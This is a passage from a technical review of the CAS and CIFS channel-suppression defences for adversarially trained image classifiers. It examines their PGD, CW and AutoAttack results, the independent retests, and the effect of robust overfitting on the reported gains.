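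These figures come from the developers' own tests, in which the attacks raise the sum of the main and auxiliary losses. Including the auxiliary loss makes the attack stronger than one on the final output alone. The module's choice of column has no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually leaves the column unchanged. In the cat example, an attacker who follows only the final loss works with a fixed cat column, which shrinks the gradient through the third channel tenfold. The auxiliary loss supplies a gradient towards the point where the column changes. But the attacks weight the two losses as in training, and a different weighting may work better for the attacker. Yan and colleagues found that CAS fails when the attack concentrates on the module, and in the 2026 retest by Gonçalves and colleagues, CAS scored below plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

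In the first ablation under this setting, the auxiliary loss alone lowers PGD-20 accuracy from 46.50% to 44.20%, and adding the multiplication raises it to 48.88%. Extra supervision of an inner layer therefore does not explain the gain. Bai and colleagues conclude that explicit channel suppression is essential, but the experiment does not establish this, because adding the multiplication also gives the later layers information about the label in training and introduces the abrupt change of column at test time. A fairer test of suppression would keep the multiplication but shuffle each column's weights among the channels. The label would still select a distinct set of multipliers, but they would no longer match the channels' importance.

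The 46.50% baseline also comes from the last checkpoint, after robust overfitting has set in. Bai and colleagues do not report a best-checkpoint score for the version without multiplication, so the ablation cannot show how much of the 4.68-point difference comes from less overfitting.

Whether the module helps depends on its position. After block 2, it lowers all four scores, reducing clean accuracy by more than 12 points. After block 3, it raises PGD-20 accuracy by 1.34 points but lowers accuracy under FGSM and CW slightly below the baseline, so Bai and colleagues' claim that this position also improves robustness holds only for PGD-20. Placing modules after blocks 3 and 4 gives the best CW score but lower clean accuracy than block 4 alone. If β was the same in both cases, dividing it by $S$ also halved the weight of the auxiliary loss at block 4, so the added module may not be the only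 cause of the difference.

Bai and colleagues attribute the poor results in early layers to inaccurate estimates of channel importance. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* gives a similar explanation. Early features contain less information about the class, so an auxiliary classifier has little basis for its predictions. The perturbation is also still small in those layers. The paper's module scales each value in a channel separately and, like Channel-wise Activation Suppressing, uses the true label in training and the predicted label at test time. It works best at the first convolution layer of the last block.

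The difference between training and test would make the early layers even worse. After block 2, the auxiliary classifier must recognise the object from only 128 averaged numbers. Its mistakes do not affect the multipliers during training, because the true label selects the column. At test time, each mistake sends wrongly weighted channels through the whole second half of the network, even for clean images. This would explain the drop in clean accuracy to 71.89%. Supplying the true label at test time could test this explanation. If clean accuracy recovered, that would indicate that the wrong columns had caused the drop.

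## Do the gains of Channel-wise Activation Suppressing survive stronger attacks?

Most of the gains from Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) do not survive stronger attacks. In the developers' own tests, CAS raises accuracy under PGD-20 and CW with all three training methods, in one case by 16 points, but it adds only 0.1 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack. When Yan and colleagues retrained CAS and aimed PGD at one of its modules, the network scored slightly below plain adversarial training.

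### Results under PGD and CW

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with adversarial training (AT), TRADES and MART, each with and without CAS. On CIFAR-10, the last checkpoints scored as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 |
| AT + CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 |
| TRADES + CAS | 85.83 | 65.21 | 55.99 | 67.17 |
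| MART | 82.16 | 63.91 | 52.67 | 49.44 |
| MART + CAS | 86.95 | 63.64 | 54.37 | 63.16 |

CAS raises PGD-20 accuracy by 1.7 to 3.2 points and also raises clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. The CW gains are far larger with TRADES (16.3 points) and MART (13.7 points). Adding CAS changes CW from the stronger of the two attacks on these networks to much the weaker.

On SVHN, CAS raises PGD-20 accuracy at the last checkpoint from 42.55% to 51.98% with AT, from 50.90% to 55.26% with TRADES and from 48.72% to 51.57% with MART. Much of the AT gain comes from reduced robust overfitting. At the best checkpoint, AT scores 53.07% alone and 54.78% with CAS, a gain of 1.7 points instead of 9.4. On CIFAR-10, the gain over AT is 2.4 points at both checkpoints. Bai and colleagues conclude that overfitting does not explain their results. That conclusion is right for PGD on CIFAR-10 but mostly wrong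 for AT on SVHN.

In a larger network, CAS again helps much more against CW than against PGD-20. At the last checkpoint of WideResNet-34-10, it adds 4.6 points under CW and 0.5 under PGD-20, whether the network is trained with TRADES or MART. VGG16 gains more at the best checkpoint, where CAS raises PGD-20 accuracy with AT from 42.23% to 49.22%. But the VGG16 baseline is weak, with only 70.32% clean accuracy, and the gain at the last checkpoint is 0.7 points.

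### The margin explanation

Bai and colleagues attribute the large CW gains to wider prediction margins. They say that suppressing channels pushes the classes further apart, which widens the gap that CW tries to close between the true class and its strongest rival. As evidence, they plot the penultimate layer's features in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar inputs near each other. With CAS, each class forms a tighter cluster and the clusters lie further apart.

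These plots are weak evidence because distances between t-SNE clusters do not reliably reflect distances in the original features, and Bai and colleagues report no direct measurements of the margins. The module could also produce the clusters by itself. All images with the same auxiliary prediction share one set of multipliers, so if the plotted features were taken after the multiplication, the multipliers would pull those images together and separate them from the rest.

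A wide margin between logits also need not mean that an attacker must change the image more. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the module made a narrow lead ten times as large without moving the point at which the prediction changed. Robustness depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the permitted limit. The TRADES network with CAS correctly classifies 55.99% of test images under PGD-20 and 67.17% under CW, so at least 11% of the images have an adversarial example that PGD finds and CW misses. The CW score therefore reflects how badly this attack performs on CAS and is little evidence of robustness.

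### Other signs of a failing attack

FGSM, a one-step attack, reduces the accuracy of the TRADES network with CAS to 65.21%, two points below its accuracy under CW, an iterative attack that should be at least as strong. The difference is nearly four points at the best checkpoint and almost six with MART. FGSM and CW use different losses, so the comparison does not prove gradient masking, but it suggests that following the gradient of CW's margin loss for many steps leads the attack in a poor direction.

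The results for NAttack, the query-based black-box attack, are stranger. Bai and colleagues ran it on 1,000 test images:

| Accuracy under NAttack (%) | CIFAR-10, no CAS | CIFAR-10, CAS | SVHN, no CAS | SVHN, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 45.05 | 83.32 | 40.36 | 75.72 |
| TRADES | 49.25 | 79.42 | 44.16 | 81.82 |
| MART | 49.05 | 81.93 | 41.66 | 80.12 |

(A single run on 1,000 images cannot give scores with two decimals, so these may be averages over several runs or shares of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.)

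On the AT network without CAS, NAttack is about as strong as PGD-20. With CAS, NAttack leaves accuracy within four points of the clean score, although PGD-20 shows that about half of the images still have adversarial examples within the same limit. CAS has therefore made these examples harder for NAttack to find, but has not removed them. Bai and colleagues give the margin explanation again, because NAttack's loss is similar to CW's. The more important reason turns out to be that NAttack has access only to the network's final output.

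Two attacks designed for defences with randomness or poor gradients are also less effective than PGD-20. The AT network with CAS keeps 53.20% accuracy under the 100-step attack with averaged gradients and 56.47% under EOT, compared with 48.88% under PGD-20. Bai and colleagues take these scores as further evidence of robustness, but CAS has no randomness for EOT to average out, and the 100-step attack uses a margin loss, which already performs badly against CAS.

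They also tested the defended networks on adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. On the CIFAR-10 PGD-20 examples, AT has 79.13% accuracy without CAS and 85.80% with it, which is one point below the clean accuracy of the network trained with CAS. This is a mild test for adversarially trained networks. Examples made on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without CAS would have been harder.

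### Margin Decomposition, larger perturbations and AutoAttack

Bai and colleagues recognised that wide margins could distort an attack's gradients. One of the two logits in the margin can dominate the gradient and pull the attack in an unhelpful direction. The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack addresses this by first working on the two logits separately and then on the full margin. They ran it against the auxiliary loss alone and against the sum of the main and auxiliary losses:

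| Accuracy under MD (%) | No CAS | CAS, auxiliary loss | CAS, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 43.35 | 46.27 | 49.56 |
| TRADES | 48.47 | 53.51 | 55.53 |
| MART | 46.99 | 49.89 | 55.75 |

CAS scores above the baseline in every row. But for their main results, Bai and colleagues attacked the final-output and auxiliary losses together, and this attack is 2.0 to 5.9 points weaker than the attack on the auxiliary loss alone.

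They also varied the perturbation limit. The accuracy of AT with CAS under PGD-20 falls from 79.15% at 2/255 to 48.88% at 8/255, 16.64% at 16/255 and 2.48% at 32/255. They treat this as proof that obfuscated gradients do not explain the robustness. The result rules out the case in which the attack has no useful gradient at all, but it does not show that PGD-20 is close to the strongest possible attack at 8/255.

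AutoAttack reduces the gains sharply:

| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Best, no CAS | Best, CAS | Last, no CAS | Last, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 46.58 | 47.40 | 41.90 | 44.74 |
| TRADES | 48.28 | 48.40 | 47.46 | 48.38 |
| MART | 47.06 | 48.45 | 45.45 | 46.39 |

With TRADES, the 16.3-point gain under CW falls to 0.9 points at the last checkpoint and 0.1 at the best, or 12 images if the attack covered the full test set of 10,000. The largest gain, 2.8 points with AT at the last checkpoint, falls to 0.8 at the best, so about two points come from less overfitting. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is smaller than under PGD and CW but still call it substantial. They report no repeated runs, and retraining the same network with another random seed could easily produce differences of this size.

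### Letting the attacker choose the target

Yan and colleagues retrained CAS and gave the attacker one more choice. Bai and colleagues had weighted the main and auxiliary losses in the attack exactly as in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker set the weight $b$ in the loss

$$\frac{1}{1+b}\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \frac{b}{(1+b)\,S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{CE}(\hat p^{\,s}, y),$$

where $p$ is the final prediction, $\hat p^{\,s}$ is the auxiliary prediction of module $s$ and $S$ is the number of modules, here two. At $b = 0$, the attack targets only the final output. At $b = 2$, the final output and the two modules each get a third of the weight. When $b$ is infinite, the attack ignores the final output and targets only the modules, either both together or one alone. In every case, the score is the accuracy of the final prediction.

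Their CAS network has 86.73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At the last epoch, it scored as follows under attack:

| Attack weight | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT, no modules | 46.62 | 44.72 | 45.95 | 55.11 |
| 0 (final output only) | 88.45 | 88.24 | 88.52 | 83.17 |
| 0.1 | 61.36 | 62.40 | 85.51 | 58.61 |
| 1 | 52.86 | 56.02 | 62.34 | 56.36 |
| 2 | 49.76 | 50.62 | 54.94 | 56.06 |
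| 10 | 47.47 | 47.70 | 49.35 | 56.03 |
| 100 | 47.04 | 46.74 | 48.36 | 56.02 |
| Both modules only | 47.06 | 46.55 | 48.31 | 56.02 |
| First module only | 45.29 | 43.22 | 44.18 | 55.99 |
| Second module only | 87.87 | 87.72 | 87.79 | 82.68 |

When PGD-20 targets only the final output, accuracy is 88.45%, higher than on clean images. Both scores come from the same network, so the attack must correct more mistakes than it causes. Moving 9% of the attack's weight to the modules ($b = 0.1$) cuts accuracy to 61.36%. At $b = 2$ it is 49.76%, three points above plain AT. When the attack targets the first module alone, accuracy drops to 45.29%, 1.3 points below plain AT. The gap is 1.8 points with CW and 1.5 with PGD-100.

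The CW results weaken the margin explanation. If wide margins had protected the network, CW would have stayed weak whichever part of the network the attacker targeted. At $b = 0.1$, accuracy is 24 points higher under CW than under PGD-20, but the gap shrinks to 9 points at $b = 1$, 5 at $b = 2$ and about 1 at $b = 100$. Against the first module alone, CW is slightly stronger than PGD-20, as it is against plain AT.

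Extra steps also do not strengthen the attack at the lower weights. At $b = 1$, accuracy is 56.02% under PGD-100 and 52.86% under PGD-20, although both attacks use the same loss and the same perturbation limit. This suggests that the gradients point the attack in poor directions. PGD-100 is the stronger attack when $b$ is 100 or more, and when only the first module is attacked.

On SVHN, where the attacker also chose the worst weight, plain AT has 50.35% accuracy under PGD-20 and 45.81% under PGD-100, while CAS has 48.47% and 43.75%. With a smaller ResNet-10 trained on Fashion-MNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothing), CAS is 1.9 points ahead of plain AT under FGSM but 1.5 points behind under PGD-100.

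### Why the final output is a poor target

Yan and colleagues do not explain why attacks on the final output fail so completely. The module's design suggests a possible explanation, but neither group has tested it.

The module's choice of column has no useful gradient, and training with the true label's column can teach the later layers to use the column as a clue to the label. If they do, changing the activations may hardly affect the answer while the column stays the same, but switching to another column changes it at once. The gradient of the final output doesn't show where that switch occurs, whereas the gradient of the auxiliary loss leads the attacker directly to it.

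The gradient of the final output can even point away from the switch. Suppose that a channel has a weight of 0.8 in the cat column and 0.2 in the dog column, while the final layer gives it a weight of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If an attack on a picture of a cat raises this channel by 0.1, the "dog" logit gains on the "cat" logit by

$$(0.3 - 0.1) \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.016,$$

so an attack on the final output takes the step. In the auxiliary classifier, however, the same step moves "dog" relative to "cat" by

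$$(0.2 - 0.8) \times 0.1 = -0.06,$$

which makes the module less likely to switch to the dog column. If the network had mistaken the clean picture for a dog, the step would push the module back towards the cat column and might correct the error. This would explain how accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy.

The results for the second module fit this account if Yan and colleagues number the modules in the order an image passes through them. In that case, the first module has already reweighted the features before they reach the second. An attacker who targets the second module then has the same problem as one who targets the final output, because the gradient does not show how to change the first module's column. Attacking the second module alone leaves PGD-20 accuracy at 87.87%, almost the same as attacking the final output.

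The account could also explain why CW does so much worse than PGD at low attack weights. When the network is confident in the right answer, the gradient of the final cross-entropy is close to zero, so even a lightly weighted auxiliary loss can steer PGD. CW uses the margin, whose gradient does not shrink with confidence, so the final output keeps steering the attack in an unhelpful direction until the auxiliary loss has enough weight to overcome it. NAttack uses only the final output, so it has no auxiliary loss to correct its direction.

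### Evidence in favour of CAS

Yan and colleagues tested a different version of CAS from the one behind the main ResNet-18 results. They trained it themselves for 120 epochs and put modules after the last two residual blocks, whereas Bai and colleagues had trained for 200 epochs with a single module at the end. CAS falls below plain AT when the attack targets the first of the two modules. When the attack targets both equally, CAS stays slightly ahead, with 47.06% against 46.62% under PGD-20 and 46.55% against 44.72% under PGD-100. The claim that CAS weakens the network therefore depends on attacking the first module of a two-module network, though a real attacker could choose to do that.

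The comparison is also a little uneven, because CAS was tested against nine versions of each attack and plain AT against one. This difference is legitimate, since CAS creates the extra targets, but more varied attacks might have lowered plain AT's score too.

A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the poor results. The retrained network has nearly the same clean accuracy as the original (86.73% and 86.79%). At $b = 2$, it also reproduces the gain in PGD-20 accuracy over plain AT, with an increase of 3.1 points compared with 2.4 in the original paper.

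The best evidence for CAS comes from attacks by Bai and colleagues on the auxiliary loss alone. Under PGD-20, CAS still outscored the network without it by 1.5 points with AT, 1.3 with TRADES and 1.8 with MART. Under the MD attack, the lead was 2.9 to 5.0 points. A single module at the end of the network may therefore withstand attacks that defeat the two-module version. However, the PGD scores probably measure the auxiliary classifier's predictions, while users rely on the final prediction.

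In that experiment, CW on the auxiliary loss left accuracies of 57.79%, 64.01% and 66.92%, which are puzzling because they are between 10 and 12 points higher than under PGD-20. These attacks did not use the final output, so it cannot have weakened them, and in the retest by Yan and colleagues CW was slightly stronger than PGD-20 against the first module. The original CW attack may have been poorly configured, which would also explain some of the large gains in the main results.

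Bai and colleagues revised their paper in January 2022, after this criticism had appeared, and kept the abstract's claim that CAS further improves the robustness of existing defences. They appear not to have published a direct reply. Yan repeated in a November 2022 thesis that there is "no guarantee" that CAS makes networks more robust.

### Conflicting AutoAttack results

The two groups also disagree about AutoAttack. At the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 41.90% to 44.74%, while Yan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 44.00% to 42.70%. Accuracy also fell in Yan and colleagues' other two comparisons, from 47.20% to 46.55% for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and from 40.60% to 39.30% for ResNet-18 on SVHN.

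Yan and colleagues used only part of AutoAttack, combining Auto-PGD with Square on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet-18, the 1.3-point deficit amounts to 26 images. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points at this sample size, so the deficit alone is weak evidence. But it matches their PGD and CW results, which reach the same conclusion with attacks that differ much more in strategy.

The baselines account for some of the disagreement. AT without CAS scores 2.1 points lower in the original paper. The full AutoAttack should be at least as strong as the reduced version, so at least part of that difference is expected. Robust overfitting also contributes. In the original paper, the AT baseline loses 4.7 points between its best and last checkpoints, while CAS loses 2.7. In the retest, CAS trails plain AT under PGD-100 by 3.8 points at the best epoch (45.69% against 49.47%), compared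 with 1.5 points at the last epoch.

Neither paper specifies whether its AutoAttack included the auxiliary losses. The standard version uses only the final output, and PGD had almost no effect in the retest when it did the same. Yet both groups report AutoAttack scores in the low to mid-forties for AT with CAS. Either they adapted the attack, or one of its components can bypass the module in another way. If Bai and colleagues used the standard version, an adapted one might lower their scores further.

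Later comparisons favour the retest. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, tested TRADES with and without CAS on WideResNet-16-4, a small network, while evaluating a defence of their own. They report the two sets of results in separate tables, but the clean scores are almost identical, which makes the comparison unusually direct:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | TRADES | TRADES + CAS |
|---|---|---|
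| Clean images | 80.98 | 80.92 |
| FGSM | 55.80 | 51.36 |
| PGD-20 | 51.83 | 46.92 |
| CW | 48.54 | 44.44 |
| AutoAttack | 47.2 | 42.7 |
| Square | 34.4 | 65.2 |
| NAttack | 69 | 80 |

CAS loses 4.1 to 4.9 points under the four white-box tests in the upper part of the table, including AutoAttack, and gains heavily under the two query-based attacks. CW is stronger than PGD-20 here, so CW is not always weak against CAS. Yang and colleagues do not say whether their white-box attacks included the auxiliary losses, and they had little reason to tune CAS carefully because they developed a rival defence. Still, Gonçalves and colleagues, who trained all their networks under one protocol, also found that CAS lowered AutoAttack accuracy, from 44.28% to 43.40%.

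Yang and colleagues ran Square, a query-based random search attack, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), and CAS kept 65.2% accuracy. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 42.7% at the smaller limit of 8/255. Random search therefore cannot account for most of AutoAttack's adversarial examples, and its gradient-based components must have found the rest.

On the first 200 test images, NAttack left accuracy at 80%, roughly the clean score, so the original NAttack results hold up in an independent test. CAS does obstruct an attacker who can only query the network and follow its final output, but an attacker with access to the weights can avoid the obstruction entirely by targeting the CAS module.

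## Does choosing channels by their effect on the prediction work better?

Yan and colleagues criticized CAS and proposed an alternative module, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), which withstands attacks on its internal components far better than CAS. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with CIFS has 48.70% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 44.72% for plain adversarial training (AT). Most of that gain is absent at the two networks' most robust checkpoints.

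CIFS scales each channel according to its relevance, which is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the channel's activation. Because the auxiliary classifier in CAS is linear, this gradient is the weight by which CAS already multiplies the channel. The two differences are that CIFS measures relevance to the two leading classes together instead of to one, and converts the relevances into nonnegative multipliers.

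### From features to multipliers

A CIFS module processes the channels of one layer in four steps:

1. An auxiliary classifier (which the paper calls a probe network) makes a preliminary prediction from the channels.
2. The module adds up the $k$ highest logits of that prediction and computes the gradient of the sum with respect to each channel.
3. A mask function turns each gradient into a multiplier of zero or more.
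4. The module multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's multiplier and passes the result to the next layer.

For channel $i$, the gradient in step 2 is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_i} \sum_{c \in T_k} u_c(f+\delta)\,\Big|_{\delta=0}.$$

Here $u_c$ is the auxiliary logit of class $c$, $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ classes with the highest logits, and $\delta_i$ is a constant added at every position of channel $i$. If the auxiliary classifier is linear and $k$ is 2, $g_i$ is the sum of the channel's weights for the top two classes. With ten classes there are 45 possible pairs, so such a module has 45 possible masks.

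The gradient of the network's own final logits would measure relevance more directly, but it would complicate training. The mask would contain first derivatives of all the later layers, so differentiating through it during training would require second derivatives. With two modules, the first mask would depend on a gradient taken through the second mask, which itself contains a gradient, so training would require third derivatives. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training less stable. The auxiliary classifier avoids the problem because its gradient involves only its own few weights and never passes through another module. An epoch of adversarial training takes 172 seconds with CIFS, slightly longer than the 166 seconds without it.

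In the main experiments, modules follow the last two blocks of the network and $k$ is 2. The auxiliary classifier is linear for the last block and a small two-layer network for the block before it. Using linear classifiers for both raised accuracy under PGD-100 slightly, from 48.74% to 49.07%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.86% to 81.52%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the earlier block's features, which a linear classifier cannot separate well.

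The training loss combines the final and auxiliary cross-entropies as in CAS, with β = 2. The true label again affects the multipliers during training, because the module replaces the top-ranked class with the true one and keeps the second-ranked class. If the auxiliary classifier ranked "dog" first and "cat" second for an attacked image of a cat, the module would use "cat" twice and drop "dog" during training, but would use both classes for the mask at test time. CIFS therefore seems to keep part of CAS's mismatch between training and testing.

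### Three ways to build the mask

Yan and colleagues tried three mask functions:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_i}} \;\text{(sigmoid)}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\big(1+e^{\alpha g_i}\big) \;\text{(softplus)}, \qquad m_i = \frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}} \;\text{(softmax)}.$$

The constant α sets how sharply the first two functions change around zero, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly softmax favours the most relevant channels. The table applies each function to a two-channel layer with relevances 2 and −1. The last column gives the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

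| Mask | Multiplier for relevance 2 | Multiplier for relevance −1 | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.64 |
| Sigmoid, α = 10 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 49.87 |
| Softplus, α = 5 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 50.38 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 51.23 |

Sigmoid works almost like an on/off switch, but its output changes gradually near zero. For example, relevances of 0.1 and −0.1 give multipliers of 0.73 and 0.27. Softplus uses positive relevances nearly unchanged as multipliers, so it amplifies any channel with a relevance above 1.

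Softmax makes the multipliers in a layer add up to 1, so raising one channel's multiplier lowers the others. The multipliers depend only on the differences between relevances, not on their signs. Relevances of −1 and −4 give multipliers of 0.95 and 0.05, the same as relevances of 4 and 1, so a channel with negative relevance can receive the largest multiplier. In a layer of 512 channels, the average multiplier is about 0.002, so most channels are scaled close to zero whether their relevance is positive or negative.

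Yan and colleagues take the sigmoid result as evidence that suppressing negatively relevant channels improves robustness, and the two higher scores as evidence that scaling channels in proportion to their relevance helps further. But the network without a mask also lacks the auxiliary loss and the hint about the label during training, so the 3.2-point gain from sigmoid may not come from suppression alone. Like the CAS paper, this one has no control with shuffled multipliers to separate these effects. The masks differ by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, which is weak evidence about which is best without repeated runs.

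The mask changes which features the network learns, in addition to damping features it would have learned anyway. In the activation plots for the class "airplane", the negatively relevant channels start at about position 300 in the plain network and at about position 100 with the sigmoid mask. With the mask, most of them have average activations below 5% of the largest. With softplus and softmax, the network relies on a few channels per class, and most of the others have low activity and weights near zero.

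The weakest classes improve a little. With the softmax mask, accuracy under PGD-20 rises from 16.7% to 22.3% for "cat" and from 25.5% to 28.8% for "deer".

### Why two classes work better than one

An attack on an adversarially trained network often pushes the true class only into second place. In a ResNet-18 without CIFS, the true class has the highest score for 46.62% of images under PGD-20, but it is in the top two for 71.71% and the top three for 81.60%. A mask based on only the top class would therefore favour the wrong class on more than half of the attacked images, whereas a mask based on the top two would include the true class on most attacked images.

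The four invented channels from the earlier comparison of "cat" and "dog" weights illustrate the difference. The last three columns give the softmax multipliers.

| Channel | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | k = 1, "cat" leads | k = 1, "dog" leads | k = 2, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.80 | +0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| B | +0.60 | −0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| C | +0.02 | +0.90 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
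| D | −0.70 | +0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

With $k = 1$, an attack that moves "dog" narrowly ahead of "cat" halves the multiplier of channel A, the best evidence for "cat", and more than doubles that of channel C, the best evidence for "dog". With $k = 2$, the same attack leaves the mask unchanged, because the sum of the two classes' weights is the same whichever class ranks first, and the later layers can still predict "cat".

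However, the mask gives no protection against attacks that switch the prediction between the two leading classes. Channel C, which does the most to change the prediction from "cat" to "dog", keeps nearly the same multiplier as channel A. A top-two mask mainly damps channels that support neither class, such as those for "ship" or "truck".

Yan and colleagues tested this by attacking the auxiliary prediction alone and then both predictions together:

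| Accuracy (%) | Clean images | Auxiliary prediction, attack on auxiliary | Final prediction, attack on auxiliary | Final prediction, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| k = 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| k = 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With $k = 1$, any image that fools the auxiliary classifier also gets the wrong final answer. With $k = 2$, at least 6% of the images fool the auxiliary classifier but still get the right final answer. Yan and colleagues describe these images as "purified" by the mask. That description is generous, because the attack was not designed to change the final answer. Attacking both predictions is a fairer test, and under that attack $k = 2$ scores 4.0 points higher than $k = 1$. Adding a third class brings in more irrelevant channels and lowers the score.

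The choice of $k$ therefore accounts for most of the improvement over AT, which scores 46.62%. The version with $k = 1$ also selects channels by their relevance but gains only 0.6 points. Its clean accuracy is the highest, at 3.1 points above AT, whereas the version with $k = 2$ is 0.7 points below AT.

### Attacks that target the modules

The attacker in the main tests can divide the attack between the final output and the two modules in nine ways, as in the retest of CAS. Each score below is the lowest of the nine results at the last epoch. The WideResNet-28-10 figures come from Yan and colleagues' presentation slides for the paper.

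| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, AT | 84.56 | 55.11 | 46.62 | 45.95 | 44.72 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, AT + CIFS | 83.86 | 58.86 | 51.23 | 50.16 | 48.70 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, AT | 87.29 | 58.50 | 49.17 | 48.68 | 47.08 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, AT + CIFS | 85.56 | 61.34 | 53.74 | 53.20 | 51.51 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, AT | 93.72 | 65.87 | 50.35 | 47.89 | 45.81 |
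| ResNet-18, SVHN, AT + CIFS | 93.94 | 66.24 | 52.02 | 50.13 | 47.49 |

CIFS raises accuracy under PGD-20, CW and PGD-100 by 4.0 to 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 to 2.2 on SVHN. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points in the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 in the WideResNet.

The scores show none of the warning signs that CAS produced. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-20 ranges only from 51.23% to 54.96% across the nine divisions, while for CAS it ranged from 45% to 88%. Attacking the final output alone lowers accuracy to 52.64%. PGD-100 and CW both lower accuracy further than PGD-20 in every division, as extra steps and the margin loss should. This is probably because the auxiliary classifier no longer determines the outcome by itself, so the final output has a useful gradient.

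Both modules seem necessary. Under PGD-100, a module after only the last block raises accuracy by 1.2 points and one after only the second-to-last block raises it by 0.1, but using both raises it by 4.0. Yan and colleagues suggest that each module refines the features further. The single-module scores come from the same ablations as the choice of auxiliary classifier, and Yan and colleagues do not report whether β stayed at 2 with only one module.

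The evaluation omits two stronger attacks. Each reported score comes from applying one division of the attack to all test images. An attacker could try all nine divisions on each image and keep whichever succeeds, which can only lower accuracy. More importantly, no attack specifically tries to push the true class out of the top two, although the network's protection now depends on keeping it there. Raising the auxiliary cross-entropy lowers the true class's probability but does not specifically push the class into third place. A loss that raises the second-strongest wrong class above the true one would do so, and the mask would then favour two wrong classes. Ordinary PGD-20 is not designed to do this, but it already pushes the true class out of the top two for 28% of images in the network without CIFS.

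### A partial AutoAttack test

Yan and colleagues also report that CIFS raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.00% to 46.20% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 47.20% to 49.75% for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and from 40.60% to 42.10% for ResNet-18 on SVHN. But they used the same reduced AutoAttack as in their test of CAS, with two component attacks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 2.2-point gain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 amounts to 44 images, or about twice the standard error of either score. CIFS scores higher in all three comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On CIFAR-10, the gains are little more than half of those under PGD-100.

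These scores also come from the last epoch, and the paper gives no AutoAttack results for the best epoch. When Gonçalves and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on their own ResNet-18 networks in 2026, CIFS scored 43.65%, slightly below AT's 44.28%.

### Best and last checkpoints

The main results compare networks at the end of training, when AT has lost much of its robustness to overfitting. The picture changes when each network is at its best epoch:

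| Accuracy under PGD-100 (%) | Best, AT | Best, AT + CIFS | Last, AT | Last, AT + CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.47 | 49.76 | 44.72 | 48.70 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.17 | 52.03 | 47.08 | 51.51 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.59 | 48.36 | 45.81 | 47.49 |
| ResNet-10, Fashion-MNIST | 63.36 | 67.21 | 60.99 | 65.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 loses 4.8 points between its best and last epochs with AT, and 1.1 with CIFS. This difference accounts for 3.7 points of CIFS's 4.0-point lead at the last epoch, so its lead at the best epoch is only 0.3 points. The best-epoch lead is somewhat larger under PGD-20 (1.3 points) and CW (1.7 points). With the WideResNet, CIFS is 2.1 points behind AT. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing redundant channels reduces the network's capacity, which they also give as the reason for the milder overfitting.

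Fashion-MNIST is the exception, with a gain of about four points at both checkpoints. The perturbation limit there is 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. But the gain depends heavily on the attack. At the last epoch, CIFS is 3.0 points behind AT under FGSM, level with it under PGD-40, and ahead only under PGD-100. Without AutoAttack scores on this dataset, it is hard to tell whether CIFS removed adversarial examples or made them harder for PGD to find.

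Yan and colleagues defend the last-epoch comparison by arguing that networks overfit when trained for too long. One of the papers they cite for this, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), recommends stopping early instead. In its experiments, stopping at a point chosen with held-out CIFAR-10 training images gave 46.9% robust error on the test set, nearly the same as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint. A developer can therefore avoid most of the damage from overfitting by saving the right checkpoint, without adding a module. CIFS still makes the choice of checkpoint matter less, but that is a smaller benefit than the four-point gain in the main results.

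### Other training methods

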